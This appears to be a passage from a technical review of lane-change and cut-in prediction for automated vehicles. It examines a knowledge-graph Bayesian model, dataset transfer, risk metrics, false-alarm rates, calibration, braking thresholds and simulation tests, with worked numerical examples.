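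The model first turns each measurement into a verbal category. A TTC of 0 to 4 seconds is high risk, 4 to 10 seconds is medium risk, and anything longer or negative is low risk. In the opening example, the target vehicle's TTC with the lorry is 5 seconds, so the risk is medium. A second later the TTC is 4 seconds and the risk is high.

These boundaries come from an earlier version of the model, which used only highD and was described in *Vehicle Lane Change Prediction based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings and Bayesian Inference* (Manzour, Ballardini and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took the boundaries from car-following studies and applied them to vehicles in adjacent lanes too. One of those studies found that TTC was closely related to braking only when it was below 4 seconds. A vehicle counts as moving straight if its sideways speed is within two standard deviations of the average.

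Categories make the inputs easy to read but discard detail. TTCs of 0.5 and 3.9 seconds fall in the same category, while 3.9 and 4.1 seconds fall in different ones. A car three metres ahead that is pulling away counts as low risk based on TTC, although the headway cue partly compensates for this.

Next, the researchers store the categories in a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object. One fact might link "vehicle 445" to "left acceleration" through the relation "lateral acceleration is", and another might link the same vehicle to its manoeuvre. Each vehicle gets a new number in every frame, so the same car a moment later is "vehicle 446". The training graph contains about 40,000 single-frame vehicles.

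A method called TransE then represents every item and relation in the graph as a list of 100 numbers, known as an embedding. It adjusts the numbers so that, for a true fact, the subject plus the relation lands close to the object:

distance = ‖subject + relation − object‖

If TransE used two numbers instead of 100 for each item and relation, a vehicle at (1, 2) plus the relation "intention is" at (3, 1) would give (4, 3). If "left change" is at (4, 3.5) and "keep lane" is at (1, 7), their distances from that sum are 0.5 and 5, so a left change is more plausible. The researchers generate five false facts for every true one by replacing its subject or object, and train TransE to give true facts smaller distances.

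### Choosing the likeliest manoeuvre

The last step applies Bayes' rule to each of the three manoeuvres. For manoeuvre h and cues e<sub>1</sub> to e<sub>n</sub>,

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e<sub>1</sub> | h) × … × P(e<sub>n</sub> | h) ÷ P(e)

and the forecast is the manoeuvre with the highest result. The table works through an invented case with three cues. The target vehicle is moving straight, it is less than four seconds from hitting a lorry, and the ego vehicle is less than four seconds behind it in the left lane. The percentages beside each cue are how often that cue occurs before each manoeuvre, as a model might learn them from careful drivers.

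| | Left change | Keep lane | Right change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| No sideways movement | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| High-risk TTC with the lorry | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| High-risk TTC with the ego vehicle | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| All four multiplied | 0.00075 | 0.002375 | 0.000625 |
| Share of the total | 20% | 63% | 17% |

The lorry is strong evidence for a left change, but the ego vehicle's approach outweighs it, so the forecast is that the driver will stay in lane. If training on risky scenes raises the 2 per cent to 20, because drivers in those scenes pull out in front of fast cars, the probability of a left change rises to 71 per cent and a left change becomes the forecast. Even a small set of risky examples could help in this way, by changing one number enough to reverse the forecast.

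The real model estimates these percentages from an embedding instead of by counting. To estimate how likely a high-risk lorry is before a left change, the researchers measure the plausibility of an artificial fact, "high-risk vehicle ahead – intention is – left change", which treats the category as if it were a vehicle. How closely this matches the true frequency depends on the embedding. When they replaced TransE with another method, ComplEx, in the 2023 version, the F1-score three seconds before the crossing fell from 93.6 to 12 per cent. Counting how often each category precedes each manoeuvre would be simpler and make a useful baseline.

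A user can at least trace the forecast by comparing the percentages for each cue, as in the table. Manzour and colleagues also have GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write an explanation using similar examples retrieved from the graph. But GPT-4 receives the forecast along with the cues, so its task is to justify that forecast, and it may do so fluently even when the forecast is wrong.

### Cues that repeat each other

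Multiplying the cues assumes that they are independent once the manoeuvre is known, but several of them overlap. A driver closing fast on a lorry, for example, tends to have both a short TTC and a short headway. Kılınç and colleagues make a similar assumption in their filter, but about successive frames rather than different cues within a single frame.

Suppose the headway in the invented case is "risky", a category that occurs before 60 per cent of left changes and 10 per cent of the other manoeuvres. If the headway is always risky when the TTC is, it adds no information, and the probability of a left change should stay at 20 per cent. The model multiplies in the headway likelihoods anyway, which counts the same lorry twice and raises the probability to 60 per cent, so the model now predicts a left change.

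Overlapping cues usually push probabilities too close to 0 or 100 per cent. If the cues all favour the correct manoeuvre, the forecast is still right and the error does not show up in the F1-score. The error matters more if the ego vehicle uses the probability to decide how hard to brake.

The published equations calculate P(e) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the cues, which would be correct only if the cues were also independent across all manoeuvres together. As a result, the three probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent. In the table's example they would be 11, 36 and 10 per cent, a total of 57. With the 20 per cent figure from risky scenes, the total would be 103. This doesn't affect the ranking, because all three are divided by the same number, but the values need rescaling before anyone treats them as probabilities.

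In their 2026 work on causes, Manzour and colleagues criticise models that treat such related measurements as independent inputs. Their own 2025 model is open to the same criticism, and they were still using it for simulated driving tests in October 2026.

### Scores on ordinary and risky lane changes

Manzour and colleagues trained one version of the model on highD and CRASH together and another on highD alone. The table gives their F1-scores.

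| Time before the crossing | Trained on both, tested on highD | Trained on both, tested on CRASH | Trained on highD, tested on CRASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s | 95.5% | 99.3% | 89.3% |
| 1–2 s | 95.8% | 91.9% | 36.1% |
| 2–3 s | 92.4% | 91.5% | 30.6% |
| 3–4 s | 76.0% | 81.8% | 21.9% |
| Whole 4 s | 90.0% | 91.5% | 50.7% |

The combined model does about as well on risky lane changes as on ordinary ones. The 2–3 second row is probably the most relevant to comfortable braking, because ordinary cut-ins often need that much warning. The 3–4 second row may make the model look better at four seconds ahead than it is. On highD, the model scores 76.0 per cent over that interval but only 65.5 per cent at exactly 4 seconds.

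The model is less accurate than some other models on ordinary lane changes. The language model LC-LLM scored 93.0 per cent on highD at 3–4 seconds. The group's 2023 version scored 98.0 per cent on highD at 2 seconds, compared with 95.0 per cent for the combined model. Learning from both kinds of lane change may have reduced accuracy on ordinary ones, although the researchers also increased the number of cues from 7 to 12.

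Computing time could be a practical obstacle. The 2023 version took 0.455 seconds per forecast on a laptop with a graphics card, which is nearly all of the half-second delay in the worked example. In that time, the gap would shrink by 4.6 metres.

### Why the highD-trained model failed

The model trained only on highD still scored 89.3 per cent in the last second, when most target vehicles would have been moving sideways. One second earlier, its score fell to 21.9 per cent. On an even mix of the three manoeuvres, random guessing would score about 33 per cent and always predicting "keep lane" about 17, which suggests that the model was missing most of the lane changes. The 2023 version had the same weakness on ordinary traffic. Four seconds before the crossing, it predicted only 46 per cent of left changes and 42 per cent of right ones, although about nine in ten of the changes it predicted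 did happen.

Manzour and colleagues conclude that training has to include risky lane changes. This is plausible, but their comparison varies two things at once, because highD contains ordinary lane changes recorded on real roads, while CRASH contains risky ones from a simulator. Simulated vehicles may hold their lanes more steadily than people do, or leave different gaps. A model trained on real traffic could fail on CRASH for those reasons even if risky drivers gave the same warning signs as careful ones.

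Testing a model on data that differs from its training data can by itself reduce accuracy. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models trained on the NGSIM recordings did not generalise well to other datasets. In *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions* (2022), Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang trained a recurrent network on highD. The network was 95 per cent accurate on other highD samples but 87.8 per cent accurate in a simulated cut-in.

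How much accuracy is lost also depends on the model. *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions* (2020) describes a test in the opposite direction, from simulation to the road. The researchers generated lane-change clips in CARLA, had people rate the risk of each, and trained models to reproduce the ratings. According to the page for the resulting *SceneGraph-Risk-Assessment dataset*, their model was 87.8 per cent accurate on real driving, compared with 70.3 per cent for an existing model trained on the same clips.

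These losses are all far smaller than the 61-percentage-point gap between the two versions of the Alcalá model at 2–3 seconds. The simulator alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole failure, although the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. The most likely explanation is that sideways movement means much the same thing in highD and CRASH, while the earlier traffic cues do not. It is unknown whether those cues differ because risky drivers behave differently or because the researchers set up the traffic differently.

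Running the highD-trained model on ordinary lane changes staged in CARLA would measure the effect of the simulator, and running it on recorded near-crashes would measure the effect of risky behaviour. It would also help to retrain the model using only data from before any sideways movement. The group's causal model found some early cues in highD under that condition, and a model that has to rely on them might predict abrupt lane changes better.

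### How far 50 scenes can go

The combined model's high scores on CRASH are also less convincing because Manzour and colleagues do not report how they divided the 50 scenes between training and testing. The 2023 version split highD by recording, with the first 48 for training and validation and the last 12 for testing, because vehicles in the same recording can behave alike.

The split between training and test data matters even more for CRASH, because each frame counts as a new vehicle. A random split by frame would put almost identical moments from the same scene into both sets, and the model could then score well by recognising scenes from its training data. A split by scene would avoid this but leave very few test cases. Holding back a fifth of the scenes would leave ten for testing, so one misjudged scene would change the share of correct forecasts by ten percentage points. Nine correct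 out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 60 to 98 per cent. Even 46 correct out of 50 would leave a range of about 81 to 97 per cent.

At 3–4 seconds, the combined model did better on risky lane changes than on ordinary ones, even though risky changes are supposed to give less warning. This may be because the scenes are too regular. The same team built all 50 and may have set up the danger in similar ways, for instance by placing a slow vehicle ahead of the target vehicle.

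The lack of safe driving in CRASH may have made the test even easier. If some simulated traffic patterns appear only in CRASH and always end in a lane change, the model can learn to predict a lane change whenever they appear. Adding simulated scenes in which a driver faces the same slow vehicle but brakes and stays in lane would test whether the model does this. The CRASH results are good evidence that a model trained on ordinary traffic can miss risky lane changes, but much weaker evidence that 50 simulated scenes are enough to fix the problem on real roads.

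### Estimating danger separately from intention

The Alcalá model was trained on risky lane changes, but it predicts only whether a vehicle will move left, move right or keep its lane, not how risky the manoeuvre will be. The ego vehicle would still have to assess whether a predicted lane change was dangerous.

Wang and colleagues, mostly at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, combine the two tasks in a single measure. At each future moment, they calculate

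risk = Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub> × c<sub>i</sub> × s<sub>i</sub>

where m<sub>i</sub> is the probability of manoeuvre i, c<sub>i</sub> is the probability of a collision if the target vehicle makes that manoeuvre, and s<sub>i</sub> is how severe the collision would be. The final score is the highest risk at any moment in the next three seconds.

One recurrent network estimates the manoeuvre probabilities. A second predicts where the vehicle will be after each manoeuvre, as a bell-shaped spread of possible positions. The collision probability is the part of that spread that would overlap with the ego vehicle if it kept to its planned path. Severity is an energy in joules:

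s = ½ × M × β² × (closing speed)²

where M is the ego vehicle's mass and β is the other vehicle's share of the combined mass. For two cars of 1,500 kg, β is one half, and a collision at 8 m/s has a severity of 12,000 joules. If a left change has a probability of 20 per cent and would lead to a collision half the time, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 12,000 = 1,200 joules. With the same probabilities at 2 m/s, it is only 75 joules.

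Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 100 joules. At 2 m/s, the combined probability of a lane change and a collision would have to reach 13 per cent to trigger the alarm, but at 8 m/s, 0.8 per cent would be enough. It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the impact would be worse. But the metric then depends on the networks getting probabilities below one per cent roughly right, which is hard to check because such collisions are rare.

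### Testing the Delft metric

Wang and colleagues tested the metric on 400 simulated cut-ins in which neither car reacted. Each car's speed varied from 20 to 39 m/s, and 85 of the cut-ins ended in a crash. They compared the metric with TTC and an older Delft risk measure that has no trained prediction model.

| Alarm | Crashes missed | Average warning before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| TTC below 3 s | 48 of 85 | 1.31 s |
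| Older risk measure | None | 2.49 s |
| Metric with predicted manoeuvres | None | 3.43 s |

The comparison with the older measure suggests that predicting the manoeuvre adds nearly a second of warning. The poor result for TTC is less informative, because the researchers calculated it only after both vehicles were in the same lane. They also chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best results on these same 400 simulated cut-ins, so despite the perfect detection rates, the alarms would probably make some errors on new cut-ins.

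All the crashes happened at closing speeds of 5 m/s or less, because the target vehicle moved over so slowly that a faster ego vehicle passed it before they could collide. The target vehicle's side took about 2.6 seconds to reach the lane marking, nearly twice as long as in the Washington near-crashes, so the metric had much more time to detect the movement.

Wang and colleagues describe one crash in detail, with the ego vehicle travelling at 31 m/s and the target vehicle at 28 m/s. The alarm came half a second after the target vehicle began to move sideways, about 2.1 seconds before the crossing and 3.2 seconds before the collision. By then the target vehicle had drifted only about 3 centimetres and was moving sideways at 0.13 m/s. This was a clear signal in the simulation, where the target vehicle had been driving exactly along the centre of its lane, but on a real road it would be indistinguishable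 from normal wobble.

The researchers also applied the metric to a real cut-in from highD. The driver behind slowed throughout, but the metric showed almost no risk because the gap was large enough to avoid a crash even without braking. The metric matched the driver's caution only after the researchers added uncertainty about the other vehicle's position, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. An automated car that responded only to this metric might therefore avoid collisions but drive closer to other vehicles than many passengers would like.

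The group's other metric leaves out severity. In *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) use the same network to predict the manoeuvre, but then forecast the vehicle's acceleration and work out which positions it could reach. This keeps the forecast closer to the physics of a moving car. The collision probability is the total probability of the positions in which the vehicles overlap, so a light touch and a high-speed crash with equal probabilities get the same score.

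### Learning intention and risk together

Another approach trains one model to predict both the lane change and its risk. The model in *Predicting lane change maneuver and associated collision risks based on multi-task learning* (2024) first extracts shared features from the traffic situation. One recurrent network then estimates the probability of a lane change and the time until it happens, and another estimates the risk level of the lane change. On highD, the model predicted about 95 per cent of lane changes 3.6 seconds before the crossing and nearly all of them within the last 2 seconds. It correctly identified 80 per cent of the high-risk lane changes.

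The study also found that in right lane changes, the danger comes mainly from the vehicles ahead and behind in the original lane. In left changes, it comes mainly from the vehicle ahead in the original lane and the one behind in the new lane, which are the lorry and the ego vehicle in the opening example. However, the "high-risk" changes are only the riskiest of those in highD, which records ordinary traffic.

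Chen took a similar approach in a 2021 thesis, estimating how risky a lane change would be before the driver completed it. Chen relied mainly on NGSIM data and used resampling to compensate for having few risky examples. Chen also traced how risk developed during each lane change and found that it typically rose, fell, or rose and then fell. Many of the lane changes with steadily rising risk were among the more dangerous ones. A single risk level assigned at the start could miss these, so the ego vehicle would need to keep updating its estimate.

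*NsBM-GAT* (2025) focuses on crash risk and combines a graph model with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of rare events from the most extreme observations. In its example cases, the model aims to predict a crash one second in advance. In one case, the risk stayed above the alarm threshold for 33 frames during a lane change, until the driver steered away. In the worked example, one second of warning would still require firm braking.

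### Training on real high-risk events

Larger collections of real events are starting to appear. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,398 high-risk events from 20 driving datasets, including 1,036 extreme near-collisions. Each event includes the vehicles' paths and a language model's description of the risk. If even a tenth of the near-collisions were cut-ins, the dataset would have about twice as many cut-ins as CRASH, with speeds and gaps measured from actual traffic.

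*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) uses drone videos of drivers changing lanes to get past a crash. These lane changes carried a higher crash risk than ordinary ones, but they took longer and happened at lower speeds. Drivers in the other lane sometimes refused to yield even after the move had begun. The researchers trained a model to predict yielding as well as the vehicles' paths, which reduced its position errors by more than 10 per cent compared with existing models and led it to predict fewer crashes that didn't happen. A model trained only on abrupt cut-ins might do badly here, because these lane changes were slow and the danger came from other drivers' reactions.

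A study of traffic conflicts comes closest to the missing test of transfer. According to its data page, *Data underlying the publication*, the researchers used highD for lane-changing behaviour and tested their method on crashes and near-crashes from the 100-Car study, the year of driving around Washington that Fitch and colleagues analysed. Both datasets come from real roads, so a simulator cannot account for any difference between them. The study detects conflicts rather than forecasting lane changes, but training a forecasting model on highD and testing it on the Washington near-crashes would show how much of the failure on CRASH was due to risky driving.

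## False alarms and how far a forecast can be trusted

In traffic, a forecasting model runs continuously, and most surrounding vehicles are staying in their lanes. Test sets usually contain a far higher share of lane changes. In the main tests of the Bayesian filter by Kılınç and colleagues, two thirds of the samples came from the seconds before a lane change. A model can score well on such a mix and still give more false alarms than correct warnings on the road.

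### Why rare events produce false alarms

At a 4-second horizon, the filter with boosted trees caught 94.4 per cent of left lane changes and 90.8 per cent of right lane changes, and it wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of lane-keeping samples. The table shows similar rates applied to 100,000 moments, assuming a model that catches 94 per cent of lane changes and wrongly flags 1.7 per cent of lane-keeping moments. The last two frequencies in the table are illustrative.

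| Moments that precede a lane change | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 (balanced test set) | 62,667 | 567 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 1,683 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 1,698 | 5% |

The model is equally good in all three rows, but rarer lane changes leave more lane-keeping moments in which it can be wrong.

Measured frequencies are both above and below 1 in 100. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports 447 hours of driving and just over 11,000 lane changes. If the four seconds before each change count as its run-up, run-ups make up about 2.7 per cent of driving time, and 61 per cent of the example model's warnings would be correct. The paper also reports 850 cut-ins, whose run-ups make up only 0.2 per cent of driving time. If a model forecast cut-ins with the same error rates, about one in ten of its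 warnings would be correct.

The cut-in figure is rough because it covers only moves from the right, and only lane changes that the drone filmed from start to finish, which were about half of the total. But many of these cut-ins were harmless, so risky cut-ins must be rarer than cut-ins in general. *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) reports that some left the driver behind a time headway of around 4 seconds, which is 132 metres at 33 m/s.

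The share of warnings that are right also depends on location. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction*, found about 80 lane-keeping samples in highD for every left change and every right change at a 3-second horizon, and 250 at a 1-second horizon. In the exiD recordings from motorway entries and exits, there were only two to eight. If the example model kept its error rates there, at least 93 per cent of its warnings would be right. Its error rates might be higher, because traffic near slip roads is harder to predict, but lane changes still make up a much larger share of the samples there than on an open motorway.

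Their best model was 99.1 per cent accurate on highD at 3 seconds, with F1-scores of 80 per cent for left changes and 83 per cent for right changes. Left changes are so rare that a model with 80 per cent precision and recall for them can wrongly flag only about 0.25 per cent of the other samples. A false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent looks excellent on a balanced test set, but it is about seven times that limit.

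Some published precision figures hide this problem. *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (2019) calculates precision as

precision = recall ÷ (recall + false-alarm rate)

and describes the result as how likely a predicted lane change is to happen. That is true only if half of all moments precede a lane change. For the example model, the formula gives 98 per cent however rare lane changes are.

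Simple danger measures also produce false alarms. Kruber and colleagues checked 36 highD tracks in which the TTC fell to 0.8 seconds or less. Five were recording errors, and in two a vehicle from the next lane was partly in the way. The other 29 happened during lane changes, often when the two vehicles' paths no longer overlapped. An alarm based on TTC alone would have warned of an imminent collision when many of these drivers were already steering out of the way.

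### False alarms per hour

The number of false alarms per hour of driving matters to passengers, but researchers usually count them per sample or per vehicle. In their early-warning tests, Kılınç and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that no more than 5 per cent of lane-keeping vehicles triggered a false alarm at any point in their recording. In highD, each vehicle is recorded for a median of only 13.6 seconds, so watching one neighbouring vehicle for an hour is equivalent to about 265 recordings. At 5 per cent, that would produce about 13 false alarms. The true number could be lower if the same few drivers cause most of them, but an ego vehicle often has several neighbours to watch, which would raise the total.

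The choice of unit can nearly double the apparent error rate within one study. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) includes an alarm that forecasts when a driver will take over from a driver-assistance system. With a target of 5 per cent, the alarm was wrong in 5.3 per cent of short intervals but in 10.0 per cent of the longer observation windows. According to the paper, neither error rate is a false-alarm rate per driving hour. The alarm caught 57 per cent of takeovers at that setting.

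### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs. When it gives a lane change a probability of 80 per cent, a lane change should follow about 80 per cent of the time. The invented model below is badly calibrated.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Lane changes that followed | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 14 | 20% |
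| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts. Here it is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.13.

Isotonic regression corrects stated probabilities that don't match how often lane changes happen, without retraining the model. It sorts a separate set of forecasts by stated probability and compares them with what happened. If lane changes were less frequent in one group than in the group with the next lower stated probability, the method merges the two. It then replaces each stated probability with the frequency of lane changes in its group, so 10 per cent might become 20 and 80 per cent might become 60. A forecast never ends up with a higher probability than one that was originally above it.

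Kılınç and colleagues applied this method to both versions of their filter, measuring calibration on the choice between keeping and changing lanes.

| Filter version | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.056 | 0.022 | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Mixture model | 0.093 | 0.036 | 89.8% | 89.4% |

One recalibration method cut the boosted trees' calibration error by more than half with no loss of accuracy. Two other methods helped less, reducing the error to 0.031 and 0.034. Each test used only about 480 samples, so the ranking of the three methods is less certain than the benefit of recalibrating.

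A model's forecasts can have a low average error but a large error in part of the probability range. Before recalibration, when the boosted trees gave a probability of 20 to 40 per cent, lane changes happened much more often than that. A car that brakes gently on weak evidence would depend on forecasts in this range.

The corrected probabilities also apply only to traffic with the same proportion of lane changes as the test set, where the odds of a lane change were 2 to 1. A forecast of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence has doubled the odds. On the road, 2.7 per cent of moments precede a lane change, so the odds start at about 1 to 36. Doubling them gives 2 to 36, a probability of about 5 per cent. Even a forecast of 99 per cent on the test set would correspond to only 58 per cent on the road. A manufacturer therefore has to recalibrate the model on continuous driving, or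 at least adjust its output for how common lane changes are on each type of road.

### Brief and lasting warnings

A warning that lasts only one frame can count as a success in a test. *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) notes that a car's controller usually reacts to the first prediction of a lane change, so such a warning can also make the car brake.

Kılınç and colleagues therefore measure warning time before the crossing in two ways. The first-touch lead starts when the probability of the correct side first reaches the alarm threshold. The sustained lead starts when that probability rises above the threshold and stays there until the crossing. If a warning appears 3 seconds before the crossing, disappears half a second later, and returns for good at 1.2 seconds, the first-touch lead is 3 seconds and the sustained lead is 1.2. In the worked example with a closing speed of 10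 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² requires 2 seconds of warning, so the car appears to have had enough time by the first measure but not by the second.

Sustained recall is the share of lane changes predicted with at least a given sustained lead. It is more informative than average lead time, which leaves out missed lane changes. A model that caught 20 of 100 lane changes, each 3 seconds early, would have an average lead of 3 seconds despite missing the other 80.

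The flip rate measures how unsteady a forecast is, as the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted manoeuvre changes. Each change could make the car start or stop braking. Ten seconds of highD contain 250 frames, so five changes would give a flip rate of 2 per cent.

Filtering improved both measures. The flip rate was about a third lower than for boosted trees that received ten frames at once. A memory of 0.2 seconds considerably raised the share of lane changes with a sustained lead of at least one second. Lengthening the memory reduced the flip rate further and lowered the boosted trees' accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when the memory had no length limit.

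The filter's advantage in sustained recall lasted up to lead times of about 3 seconds. When one momentary warning counted as a detection, the filter performed much like the same trees without it, and the ten-frame version did better at long lead times, although all of them caught few lane changes that early. Filtering mainly makes a warning steadier once there is evidence of a lane change.

A car cannot predict with certainty whether a warning will last. It can wait to check that the warning persists, but this leaves less time to react. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 metres during a 0.2-second wait.

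### What unexpected braking does

Needless braking disturbs passengers, and it can endanger the driver behind. If that driver copies the ego vehicle's braking after a delay, the gap between them shrinks by the delay multiplied by the speed lost. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 3 metres if the ego vehicle slows by 2 m/s, and by 13 metres if it slows by 20 mph (8.9 m/s). In the second case, a driver following 10 metres behind would have to brake harder than the ego vehicle to avoid hitting it.

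NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) provides some field evidence from the US. It closes a four-year inquiry into reports that Tesla cars slowed for no apparent reason while cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance system was on. The inquiry covered 695,000 cars. The agency received 1,182 complaints, or about 25,900 including reports to Tesla. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, an average deceleration of 1.5 to 9 m/s². Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

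NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but it added that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after software updates in early 2022. NHTSA did not give a rate per kilometre, and complaints rose around times of publicity. The result may also be less reassuring for driverless cars, which have nobody ready to press the accelerator.

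Braking caused more harm in a much smaller fleet of automated cars made by Zoox, a robotaxi company. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by the 258 vehicles contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. In its recall report, Zoox stated that the software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". Of these cases, this is the closest to a false forecast of a cut-in. According to the NHTSA recall notice, a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind, for example, could trigger the braking, which is especially dangerous in that situation. Zoox had updated the software in all its vehicles by November 2024.

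Automatic emergency braking can brake even harder. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation of false activations in Honda CR-V and Accord cars in 2024, it listed 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. The investigation covered around 3 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries in a separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport. These are mostly allegations about systems that react to supposed obstacles, so they show that a false alarm can have serious consequences, but not how often forecasts of lane changes would cause crashes.

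Safety studies sometimes leave out the effects of false alarms. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) estimates how anticipation affects collision risk, using a prediction accuracy of 99.7 per cent for real cut-ins. It ignores false predictions on the grounds that they do not increase collision risk. That is reasonable for collisions with the vehicle ahead, but braking for a false alarm can increase the risk of being hit from behind.

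### Choosing the warning threshold

A car has to weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed cut-in. Let p be the probability that the target vehicle will cut in, F the harm from braking if it does not, and M the additional harm from not braking early if it does. M is usually less than the harm from a crash, because the car can still brake once it detects the vehicle moving over.

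Early braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and waiting has an expected cost of pM. Braking is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives the threshold

p > F/(F + M)

If missing a risky lane change is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of one is above 10 per cent. A car that followed the usual rule of predicting the most likely manoeuvre would wait far too long. Shi and colleagues account for this in their model with trends by using a decision rule that penalises missed lane changes more than false alarms.

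The threshold also depends on how hard the car brakes. The costs below are invented. M is lower for gentler braking because it prevents less of the harm.

| Early response | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Harm avoided if the cut-in happens (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| Firm braking | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Gentle braking | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |

Gentle braking is worthwhile on much weaker evidence than hard braking because, as braking becomes gentler, its drawbacks shrink faster than its benefit. Under these assumptions, a cut-in warning that is right one time in ten would justify gentle or firm braking but not hard braking.

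The worked example shows why gentle braking can keep much of the benefit. Suppose the ego vehicle gets a weak warning 3 seconds before the crossing and sees the target vehicle move sideways 1 second before it. If the ego vehicle ignores the weak warning, it must brake at 3.3 m/s² to keep its 5-metre margin. If it brakes at 1 m/s² for the two seconds in between, allowing for the half-second delay each time, it then needs only 1.9 m/s². If the forecast is wrong, the car has lost 2 m/s of speed.

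Honda (2015) announced a cruise control system for the European CR-V that estimates the likelihood of a cut-in up to five seconds ahead. The system brakes mildly at first, while an icon shows the driver why the car is slowing, and then brakes harder to keep a safe distance. The announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

A car can also cancel a gentle response with little disruption. In *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022) drove an automated car at 40 km/h towards a junction that another vehicle was approaching from the side. The car slowed, predicted about two seconds later that the other vehicle would turn away, and returned to its original speed. The researchers count this as a false positive that increased safety in an uncertain situation. However, there was no traffic behind the car, so the test left out one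 of the main drawbacks of a false alarm, its effect on following vehicles.

The threshold for braking should be higher when someone is following closely, because a false alarm then does more harm. If every false alarm does four times as much harm, the threshold in the table rises from 5 to 17 per cent for firm braking and from 1 to 4 per cent for gentle braking. A warning that is right one time in ten would then justify only gentle braking. A higher closing speed lowers the thresholds, because it makes a missed cut-in more harmful.

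The formula treats braking as a single decision, but a car that waits can decide again a moment later with better evidence. Early on, each second of waiting adds little to the braking the car will need, but near the crossing it adds far more.

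## Whether early warning prevents collisions in simulation

Most of the accuracy scores in the earlier sections come from open-loop tests, in which the forecast does not affect the scene. Testing whether a forecast prevents collisions requires a closed-loop test, in which the car acts on the forecast and the scene changes as a result. Researchers usually run closed-loop tests in a simulator, where they can repeat the same dangerous cut-in with and without the forecast.

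### Turning a forecast into an action

Manzour and colleagues used a simple decision rule in their driving tests of October 2026. As soon as their model predicts a lane change, the ego vehicle treats the target vehicle as if it were already in the predicted lane. It then gives each lane a risk score by adding up 1/TTC for every vehicle it is closing on there:

lane risk = Σ 1/TTC

The ego vehicle chooses the available lane with the lowest score. If that is its own lane, it stays there and adjusts its speed.

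Three seconds before the crossing in the opening example, the target vehicle is 40 metres ahead and the closing speed is 8 m/s, so the TTC is 5 seconds. Without a forecast, the ego vehicle's lane counts as empty, so its risk is zero. With the forecast, its risk is 1/5, or 0.2. If the motorway had a third lane further to the left, and the only car there had a TTC of 20 seconds, that lane's risk would be 0.05 and the ego vehicle would move into it.

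The rule has a flaw when there are only two lanes, as in the actual example. Once the ego vehicle counts the target vehicle as being in the left lane, it counts only the lorry in the right lane, with a TTC of about 6 seconds and a risk of 0.16. Taken literally, the rule would send the ego vehicle into the right lane, where the target vehicle still is. The check on whether a lane is available presumably prevents this, but the paper does not describe that check. Counting the target vehicle in both lanes until it has moved over would be safer.

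The rule also ignores how likely the lane change is, so a forecast of 51 per cent has the same effect as one of 99 per cent. Like any rule based on TTC, it misses small gaps between vehicles travelling at the same speed.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

When the Alcalá car stays in its lane, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets its acceleration. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published this model of car-following in 2000. It calculates

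acceleration = A × [1 − (V/V<sub>0</sub>)<sup>4</sup> − (g\*/g)<sup>2</sup>]

where A is the car's maximum acceleration, V its speed, V<sub>0</sub> the speed it would choose on an empty road, g the gap to the vehicle ahead and g\* the desired gap. The desired gap is

g\* = g<sub>0</sub> + hV + Vv/(2√(AB))

where g<sub>0</sub> is the gap when stationary, h the desired time headway, v the closing speed and B a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road the last term in the first equation disappears, and the car accelerates smoothly towards its chosen speed. When the gap is smaller than desired, the same term makes the car brake, and braking increases with the square of the shortfall.

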